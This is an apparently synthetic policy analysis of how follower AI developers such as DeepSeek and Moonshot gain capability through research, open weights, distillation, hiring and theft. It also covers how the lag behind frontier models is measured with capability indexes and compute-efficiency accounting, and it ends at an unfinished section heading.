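# Where Followers' AI Capability Comes From: Measuring Theft, Weight Releases, Distillation, Publication and Hiring

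## What does it mean for AI capability to spread from one developer to another?

A few companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, build the most capable AI models. Other developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China, often reach a similar level some months later. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time. A follower is a firm or country whose best model is behind the frontier. The lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and a follower's model reaching the same level.

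Followers cover part of that distance with their own research and computing power, and part of it with other people's earlier work. People disagree about the proportions, which matter for policy. Export controls on chips do little about a follower that downloads its models, and a follower can learn from published papers even if companies tighten security at their data centres.

Researchers call the spread of AI technology diffusion. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies from Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier defined it as the spread of artifacts, such as trained models, datasets, code and insights about algorithms, among different actors. The cases centre on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model seven months later, while Meta, which set out to replicate GPT-3, took 23 months. OpenAI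 never released GPT-3 itself, but the other companies had a description of how OpenAI had built it and knew that the approach worked. Capability can therefore spread without other developers obtaining the original model.

### What goes into a frontier model

A model of this kind is a network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly those units are connected. Developers adjust the weights using a very large number of examples to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the finished weights can run and modify the model.

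In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) named algorithms, data and hardware as three inputs to a model. Algorithms include the design of the network and the training recipe, which is the order and settings of the training steps. Many of these methods are algorithmic secrets, which developers keep to themselves, and Toner notes that a single sentence can be enough to reveal one. The data include trillions of words of text from the internet, human-written examples of good answers, and text written by other AI models. Hardware supplies the computing power, or compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, the largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People are a fourth input, because they choose the recipe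 and fix the training run when it fails.

The same review puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of that money goes to finding out what works. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI used about $12 million of compute on GPT-3's final training run and about $49 million on the whole project, including experiments and trial and error. Both figures have wide error ranges. Much of what passes between developers is valuable because it spares the recipient some of that experimentation.

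Training proceeds in stages. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented them in unusual detail in *K2-Horizon* (2026) and published the data, code and logs for six models. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The team's largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, and acquired most of its knowledge at this stage. The team then trained it on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with more long documents, more code and records of AI agents at work. Frontier developers now commonly include such a "midtraining" stage, but Singhal, Jennings and colleagues note in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) that these developers have published little about how they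 build it.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training reinforces the better ones. The grader may be as simple as a program that checks whether code passes its tests. In 13.3 days, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to make five specialist versions of its largest model, merged their weights into a single model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning.

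*Controllable AI* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as a way to elicit and format abilities the model already has, more than a way to add new ones. If so, a follower that copies a rival's answers still needs a strong pretrained model. But another developer's work can also enter during pretraining, the largest stage of training. About 10 trillion of the K2 Team's pretraining tokens were synthetic, and models from OpenAI and Alibaba generated much of that text.

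### The five channels

A channel is a way one developer's work raises another's capability. The five channels in the debate differ in what they transfer.

Published research spreads ideas, but a developer still needs data, chips and engineers to use them. A paper may explain a new network design, list the settings of a training run, or show that a method works at scale. When EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3, it used the training settings in OpenAI's paper instead of searching for its own. Rethink Priorities estimated that this saved about one month, with a 90 percent range of zero to three months.

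An open-weight model is a finished model whose weights anyone may download. A follower can run it on its own machines, train it further, or use it to generate any amount of text, and the original developer cannot recall it. Developers usually release the weights without the training data or an account of the decisions behind them, so the weights are more useful for modifying the model than for building a stronger one from scratch.

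Distillation transfers training data from one developer to another. The follower sends requests to a stronger model, usually through an API (a paid interface that lets outsiders use a model without holding its weights), and trains its own model on the replies. If the stronger model shows its reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it writes before an answer, the follower can collect that too. Companies count suspected distillation in exchanges, where one exchange is a request and its reply. Toner stresses that nobody can take a whole model this way, because distillation speeds up or replaces only some phases of the follower's training and the follower must carry out the rest. Companies also routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the smaller and cheaper Flash series.

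People who change employers carry know-how, including the kind that nobody writes down. The K2 Team's logs give an idea of this know-how. Late in one pretraining run, the loss, a measure of prediction error, jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarting from the most recent saved copy repeatedly led to the same failure, and the run got past that point only when the team went back to a copy about 3,500 steps older. The team went back to an older copy in this way 40 times while pretraining its largest model. It also found that, of three candidate data mixes, the one that did best in small trial runs would probably do worst at a larger scale. An engineer who has dealt with problems like these brings a sense of what to try first. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may stop that engineer from passing on specific information, but, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues, they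 do not stop tacit expertise from spreading.

An intruder or a disloyal employee might steal a weights file of several terabytes, a training dataset, or a few lines from an internal message that reveal an algorithmic secret. Stolen weights give the thief the model's abilities at once, without the team, months of work or budget needed to train it, but a stolen training recipe is of little use to someone without the chips to follow it.

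The channels overlap. A newly hired researcher may know methods that the old employer never published, and whether the transfer counts as hiring or theft can depend on what the researcher discloses and in what form. Open-weight models can also serve as teachers for distillation. The K2 Team ran Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on its own cluster, had it write and solve office tasks, and kept about 320,000 records of that work as training data. This could count as a weight release or as distillation, and counting it as both would exaggerate the total.

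The word "theft" adds to the confusion because people use it for several channels at once. In April 2026, Toner testified at a Senate hearing titled "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation". Much of her testimony concerned distillation, which the American companies treat as a breach of their terms of service. Whether it is also legally theft is a separate question. When measuring where capability comes from, it helps to reserve the word for taking weights, data or secrets by intrusion or through an insider.

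### Using a capability and building it

A customer who pays for an API can use a frontier model without being able to make one, and can lose access to it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign national, and the company disabled both for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Fortune*). It could not separate foreign users from domestic ones at short notice, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026). International access to the more widely used model resumed on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

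Open weights make access to a model more durable, and running a model costs far less than creating it. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that one copy of BLOOM, an open-weight model similar to GPT-3, could produce 150 million words in a day for about $240 of compute. Even the largest deployment that seemed viable would have cost around 20 percent as much as developing the model (range 10 to 68 percent). By then, hundreds to thousands of people could run a model of this class on their own. But as far as Cottier could establish, the only developers that had built one were companies with more than $10 million in capital and machine learning among their main activities, sometimes with academic or state partners. A follower that runs somebody else's weights can therefore use today's model but may be no closer to producing the next one.

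A firm can also catch up without its country catching up, because a country's lag depends on its best model, whoever built it. If an engineer leaves the leading Chinese developer for a weaker Chinese competitor, the competitor may catch up considerably while China's position does not change. Sharing among a country's firms can still help the country if the leading firm learns from the others. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that something like this happens in China, where most AI labs publish their weights and code, and that this openness helps the country innovate close to the frontier despite limited compute.

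The distinction between using and building models matters in practice for most states other than the United States and China, which control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that smaller countries can realistically aim to control how they run and deploy models, but not to train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

### What "comes from" means

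When we say that part of a follower's capability comes from a channel, we mean that the follower would have achieved less, or achieved it later, without that channel. The channel's counterfactual effect is the size of that difference, which can be measured in time or in ability. If a follower reached some test score at date T, but would have reached it at a later date T* without the channel, the effect is T* − T, in months. At a fixed date, the effect is the gap between the model's actual score and the lower score it would have had without the channel.

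Proof that a follower used a channel does not establish how much the follower gained from it. In a hypothetical case, a follower's model reaches a certain score in June, and a rival's server logs show that the follower collected a million exchanges with the rival's model and trained on them. If the rival had blocked those requests, the follower would have used an open-weight teacher instead, obtained slightly worse data, and reached the same score in July. Distilling from the rival therefore saved it one month. If no suitable open-weight teacher had existed either, the follower would have had to pay specialists to write the examples and would have reached the score the following March, so distillation would have saved it nine months. The server logs would be identical in both cases, because the time saved depends on what the follower would have done without the rival's data.

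A similar pattern appears in attempts to replicate GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimated how much the lack of publicly available training code slowed two of them. Its best guesses were two months for EleutherAI (range one to six months) and two weeks for Meta (range one to six weeks), which probably had more talent and resources to write its own code. These are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that an artifact's value depends heavily on who receives it, and that a well-resourced follower may use a channel freely without depending on it much.

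The effects of separate channels may not add up to 100 percent, because two channels may work only in combination or may substitute for each other. Any division of credit between them therefore depends partly on the method used.

Raising a follower's capability is also different from shortening its lag. An academic paper that let every developer train twice as efficiently would raise a follower's capability but leave its lag roughly unchanged. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of a race between a leader and a follower, assumes that the follower advances partly through knowledge from the leader, and that this flow stops if the follower overtakes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in the actual industry knowledge also flows the other way, because the leading companies read their followers' papers and hire from them. It distinguishes three things a developer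 with little compute can do: invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Only invention offers a way to overtake, since copying and distillation mainly help a follower catch up, although a follower that has caught up is better placed to get ahead later. Any of the three narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

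## How far behind are the followers, and is the gap closing?

In 2026 the best Chinese and open-weight models were roughly two to eight months behind the best closed American models, which outsiders can use only through their developers. The estimate depends on who measured the lag and how. Its size matters for attribution because a three-month lag leaves more catching up to explain than an eight-month lag.

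### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is of little use for comparing models over several years, because early models score near zero, later ones score near 100 percent, and it barely distinguishes between models at either extreme. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score. The 2025 paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the approach, which resembles Item Response Theory, a statistical method for comparing students who took different exams.

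According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose capability improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark results. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

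The scores are inexact. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a 90 percent interval from 148.4 to 159.3, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. New results can also change old scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in an earlier version of the data and 146.5 in this one.

### Turning scores into months

Analysts usually measure lag backward from the follower's present level. A follower's score rarely equals that of any frontier model, so the analyst has to choose a point of comparison. Suppose the frontier stands at 150 on 1 January, 156 on 1 May and 162 on 1 September, and a follower releases models scoring 142, 144 and 154 on the same dates. On 1 September the follower's lag could be any of the following.

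| Method | Point of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Next frontier model above | 156, on 1 May | 4 months |
| Next frontier model below | 150, on 1 January | 8 months |
| Fitted trend lines | The follower's line is at 152.7, which the frontier's line passed in late February | About 6 months |

The trend lines use all the releases, so one unusually good or bad model has less influence. They can also hide a real change of pace.

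In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) applied all three methods to Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. The estimated lag depended more on the choice of index than on the choice of method. On a preliminary ECI score, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when compared with neighbouring frontier models and 6.1 months behind when compared using trend lines. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives more weight to coding and agent tasks, the lags were 1.2 to 1.6 months and 2.9 months, respectively.

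The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Estimating it requires a forecast, and it can be much longer than the backward-looking lag if the follower is improving more slowly than the leader.

### The gap between the United States and China

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the ECI has come from the United States. In data running to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

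The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, measured the gap in points instead. The interactive version of its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, gives values read by eye from an Epoch AI chart. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3, whose training methods are in dispute, at 158. SCSP cautions that this kind of convergence does not show how much of the gain came from China's own progress and how much from distillation.

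Dividing the gap by the frontier's rate of progress converts points into months. Epoch AI put that rate at about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 5 points is roughly four months (5 ÷ 14 × 12).

The lag in months depends on how fast the frontier is rising. It rose 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). At that faster pace, a 5-point gap is about three months. The conversion works badly for 2023, when a 26-point gap at 14 points a year would have meant a lag of 22 months, well above the 14-month maximum in Epoch AI's own series. The frontier moves in jumps, so a follower can be many points behind a model that is only a few months old.

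### The gap between open and closed models

Chinese developers have released many of the strongest open-weight models, so comparisons of open and closed models come closest to continuing the US-China series. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months rather than four, which is another reason to treat the conversion as rough.

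In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) gives a more recent estimate. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. For each open model, he measured the time between the public release of the first proprietary model that scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. This is the "next model above" method, which gives the shortest lag.

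By this count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, was 64. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models with a score of 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. So American followers can trail Chinese ones even though the frontier developers are also American.

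### What distorts the figure

Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its general ability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that the ECI inherits this problem. The *FAQ* also notes that developers may publish only their best results, which Epoch AI tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards.

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a government body that tests AI models, ran its own suite and found the model similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two with unpublished questions. On one of these, which asks a model to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored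 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent.

Readers might suspect CAISI of favouring American models, because its remit includes assessing "adversary AI systems". But it reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty test setup less likely. *How far behind are open models?*, a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern, with open models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones.

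Tuning may not explain all of that difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 95 percent on CAISI's three public mathematics tests, so those tests could show only a small gap between them. The private tests may also measure skills in which followers are weaker for reasons other than tuning.

Estimates of how far a single model lags can differ by months. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed it between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, then less than three weeks old. The blogger yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matched it to GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

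Unreleased models distort the lag in the other direction. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company gave the model to selected organisations on 7 April and publicly released Fable 5, which has about the same estimated ECI score, on 9 June. If a follower had reached that level on 9 September, its lag would have been three months from the public release, five from the limited launch and six and a half from the first known internal use. Followers also hold back finished models, so the true lag between laboratories could be longer or shorter than the public one. scaling01 thinks it is longer, partly because American companies test for safety more thoroughly before release.

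Release dates are staggered too, so the lag depends on the day of measurement. A follower's lag is shortest just after it launches a model and grows each day until its next launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in a month without any change to the model. The 5-point gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 also depended on the date. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported the same gap between open and closed models on 1 September, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that two other closed models had reached 166 by mid-October, and two more stood higher.

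A single score also hides differences between skills. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had it try to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Both results can be right because they measure different skills, but neither measures the overall lag.

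These indexes also leave out cost. AISI calculated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Comparing models at equal cost could therefore put some followers closer to the frontier.

### Is the gap closing?

The large fall in the ECI gap came before February 2025. Since then, the gap has moved between roughly 3 and 9 points with no steady direction. The gap in points can be a misleading measure of how many months behind followers are, because the frontier sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. A follower that stayed seven months behind throughout would have seen its gap in points nearly double, and the same gap in points means a shorter lag in months after the acceleration than before it.

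Whether the gap in months is closing depends on the starting date. yaroslavvb's series falls from nearly ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2–3.5 months in 2026. Raschka's figures for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro also fall. But Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, about as close as Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release. Epoch AI's average gap for open models rose from three months to four.

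Governments have tested hacking ability more consistently than any other AI capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models because it did not try to optimise their performance. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's separate index of cyber skills, found a somewhat longer lag for the later GLM-5.3.

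Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in the spring, and no comparable open model had been released when AISI ran its tests in July. Moonshot released one in October. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI reported that Moonshot's model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks and that the gap had "broadly held", so the followers had kept pace during a period of fast progress but had not got closer.

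Forecasts of when followers will catch up are much weaker evidence. Mozilla fitted trends to time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and found that they doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones. scaling01's trend lines showed Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but never on the ECI. scaling01 also forecast that Chinese models would not reach Mythos Preview's level on the ECI, an estimated 161 points, until March 2027. In November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and Fable 5.1 scores 166 on the ECI. Unless Kimi K3.1 Pro does much worse on the ECI than on Raschka's index, a Chinese developer reached Mythos Preview's level at least four months ahead of the forecast.

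## How much do followers' own computing power and research explain?

A follower may trail by only a few months because it bought more chips or its researchers found better methods, rather than because it borrowed much. Any estimate of what papers, open weights, distillation, hiring or theft contributed therefore needs a baseline of what followers can do by themselves. Economists use a method called growth accounting to divide a country's growth between more machines and better technology, and it works for AI in much the same way.

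### Dividing progress between computing and methods

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). With better algorithms or data, a developer needs fewer operations to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines the two in a quantity that researchers call effective compute:

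E = A × T

E is effective compute, T is training compute, and A is the efficiency gain over some older method. If a model needs one-fifth of the compute that the older method would have needed, A is 5. Because A and T multiply, analysts use logarithms to work out how much each contributed:

growth in log E = growth in log A + growth in log T

Suppose a follower trained one model with 10^24 FLOP in 2024 and another with 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026, and that matching the second model with 2024 methods would have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Effective compute has then grown 40-fold, which is a factor of 4 from more computing multiplied by a factor of 10 from better methods. Computing therefore explains log 4 ÷ log 40, or 38 percent, of the growth, and methods the other 62 percent.

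Nobody observes A directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, researchers usually calculate it as the part of progress that training compute doesn't explain, just as economists calculate productivity. A therefore includes every other source of progress, including borrowed ideas. In the example, the factor of 10 could be the product of 2.5 from the follower's own research, 2 from published methods and 2 from training on a rival's outputs. The calculation would give the same result if all of it came from the follower's own work.

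Distillation raises A because analysts normally count the compute that went into the new model but not what the rival used to train the teacher. Hidden computing power raises A in a similar way. If the follower had secretly used twice as many operations in 2026 as outsiders believed, its methods would have improved fivefold rather than tenfold.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how much can remain unexplained. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and speculatively puts o1, the OpenAI reasoning model it resembled, at ten times that, or 4 × 10^25. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1 was first previewed. Even if methods across the industry were becoming ten times more efficient each year, four months of progress would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of only about 2.2. The remaining factor of four to five could come from DeepSeek's own research, from distillation,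 from R1 being somewhat weaker than o1, or from an error in the estimate for o1.

### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers have mainly estimated the growth of A either by tracking how the minimum compute needed to reach a chosen level of capability falls over time, or by fitting a statistical model to many systems at once. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues mainly used the second method, with data on hundreds of language models, and found that efficiency roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's survey lists this estimate alongside later ones by Scher, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

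| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Scher's overall best guess, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including later training stages | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, which leaves few models to compare. A single odd pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain in training efficiency repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 244 million times.

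Ho and colleagues' model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is a more serious problem for studying followers. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. It also rules out the differences between developers that any account of catching up has to explain. These figures describe the pace of the whole field, so they cannot show how efficient DeepSeek or Moonshot is.

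Much of the gain may come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of seven published recipes and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the efficiency gains were 12-fold from the newest data and 3.7-fold from the newest recipe. Any follower could have downloaded that data and those recipes, so an analyst could easily mistake their effect for the follower's own ingenuity. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models because they have more capacity to absorb lower-quality text.

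Their results also show that contributions measured separately need not multiply to the combined gain. Gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but changing the data and the recipe together raised efficiency by 57 percent a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

Some useful research barely affects A. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of techniques that make long inputs practical by reducing the memory a model needs to process them. One of these techniques, multi-head latent attention, came from DeepSeek. Such work adds little to a follower's score on a measure based on training compute.

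### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula E = A × T assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by retraining small language models with older components. Most of the individual changes they tried reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two at every training scale they tested.

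The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design, to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute budget of a notable 2023 model, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and got a 352-fold saving. They calculated a further 3.7-fold saving from the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule of increasing model size and training data in equal proportion, and a 2.6-fold saving from the other improvements they counted.

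Together these gains come to about 3,360-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate for 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new algorithms have helped developers with large budgets much more than those with small budgets.

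*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of the idea:

E = min(A, T) × T

In this model, a better algorithm doesn't help a developer that lacks the compute to use it. Suppose a leader has T = 100, a follower has T = 10, and both start with A = 10, so their effective compute is 1,000 and 100. If somebody publishes a method that raises A to 100, the leader's effective compute rises to 10,000, but the follower's stays at 100 because it has too little compute to use the method. The leader's effective compute goes from 10 times the follower's to 100 times.

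The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that methods have improved. Ho and colleagues looked for changes in how performance scales with compute and found them negligible, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too few suitable models to test for them. Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments, but their LSTMs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so their result for 2023 extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. The effect probably also matters less for the leading Chinese developers than for universities. R1's estimated compute was about 300 times the 2023 budget in that calculation, easily enough to benefit from the Transformer and from Chinchilla scaling. Newer methods that help only at the very largest scale could still favour the leaders over Chinese developers.

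### Can a follower make up for a tenfold gap in compute?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's lead over them was larger still. A rough calculation converts a gap of this kind into time:

lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth of the frontier's effective compute)

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, if methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is 11 months behind. If methods improve tenfold a year, the lag is a little over seven months. If the frontier's training compute hardly grows, the lag is about a year even when methods improve tenfold a year.

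These lags are at or above the top of the measured range of two to eight months. A follower with a tenth of the compute could be only four months behind if it used that compute about three to four times as efficiently as the leader. But the calculation assumes that both start with equally good methods. A follower that could learn nothing from anyone else would probably have worse methods, so outside knowledge may already contribute a lot to the follower's capability before it gains any special advantage.

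Epoch AI sees some reasons to think followers could get the extra efficiency from their own research, but it thinks the companies with the most compute are more likely to innovate faster. Developers short of compute have more reason to look for ways to save it, and less to lose if a gamble fails. DeepSeek developed GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, as well as its memory-saving form of attention. But the leaders can test more ideas and test them at larger scale. Google and OpenAI were responsible for Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

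Epoch AI is also sceptical that followers could close the gap by copying. Copying can be quick, as when a small academic team came fairly close to matching DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. But a follower that understood a new model's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader continued to improve. In other industries, one study found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. The study measured market value rather than compute efficiency, but an effect of that size does not suggest that other firms' research could replace nine-tenths of a developer's chips.

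The way MiniMax and Zhipu use their compute is more direct evidence. Both use much more of it on experiments than on final training runs, and they could skip most of those experiments if copying gave them finished recipes. Epoch AI concludes that spillovers have not removed the cost of research, which seems right. But this does not show that the companies invent most of what they use, because some of the experiments may be attempts to get other people's ideas to work on their own data and chips. A breakdown of the experiments by purpose would help to separate invention from imitation.

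Epoch AI doubts that followers can fully offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute. It considers distillation the most promising substitute, one that probably reduces the compute needed several-fold but less than tenfold. Followers can also narrow the gap by training much larger models.

### Kimi K3 and the effect of scale

*Kimi K3* (2026) describes Moonshot AI's July 2026 model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that include its weights. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on its predecessor, reports 1 trillion.

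K2 and K3 are both mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised sub-networks ("experts") but use only a few for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts. This design lets a model store a lot of information while its training compute depends on the active parameters, not the total. K2 has 32 billion active parameters, and the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion.

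A common estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which by this formula took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. With the same number of tokens, K3 would have needed 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.25 times as much. At the growth rates used above, that increase alone equals four to six months of progress at the frontier. The estimate would be higher if K3 was trained on more tokens.

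Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 because of its new design, training recipe and data. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains two of the design changes. One reduces the memory and computation needed for long inputs, and the other lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier layers. Multiplying the 3.25-fold increase in computing by the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency gives an eightfold increase in effective compute, of which more computing explains 56 percent and better methods 44 percent.

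An eightfold increase is equivalent to about seven to ten months of frontier progress, and the two models came out a year apart. So greater scale and Moonshot's stated efficiency gain could account for most of the progress K3 needed to keep pace. This rough estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and relies on Moonshot's own figure of 2.5, which may include gains from borrowed methods or distilled data. Still, a sudden improvement in a follower's model is not in itself a sign of copying.

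The price also suggests that K3 relied on a lot of computing power. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not sell its model at a discount. It charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot ran short of computing power within days of the launch and stopped accepting new subscribers. A follower has to divide its chips among training, experiments and customers, so a successful release can leave it with less computing power for the next model.

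### Where Chinese developers get their compute

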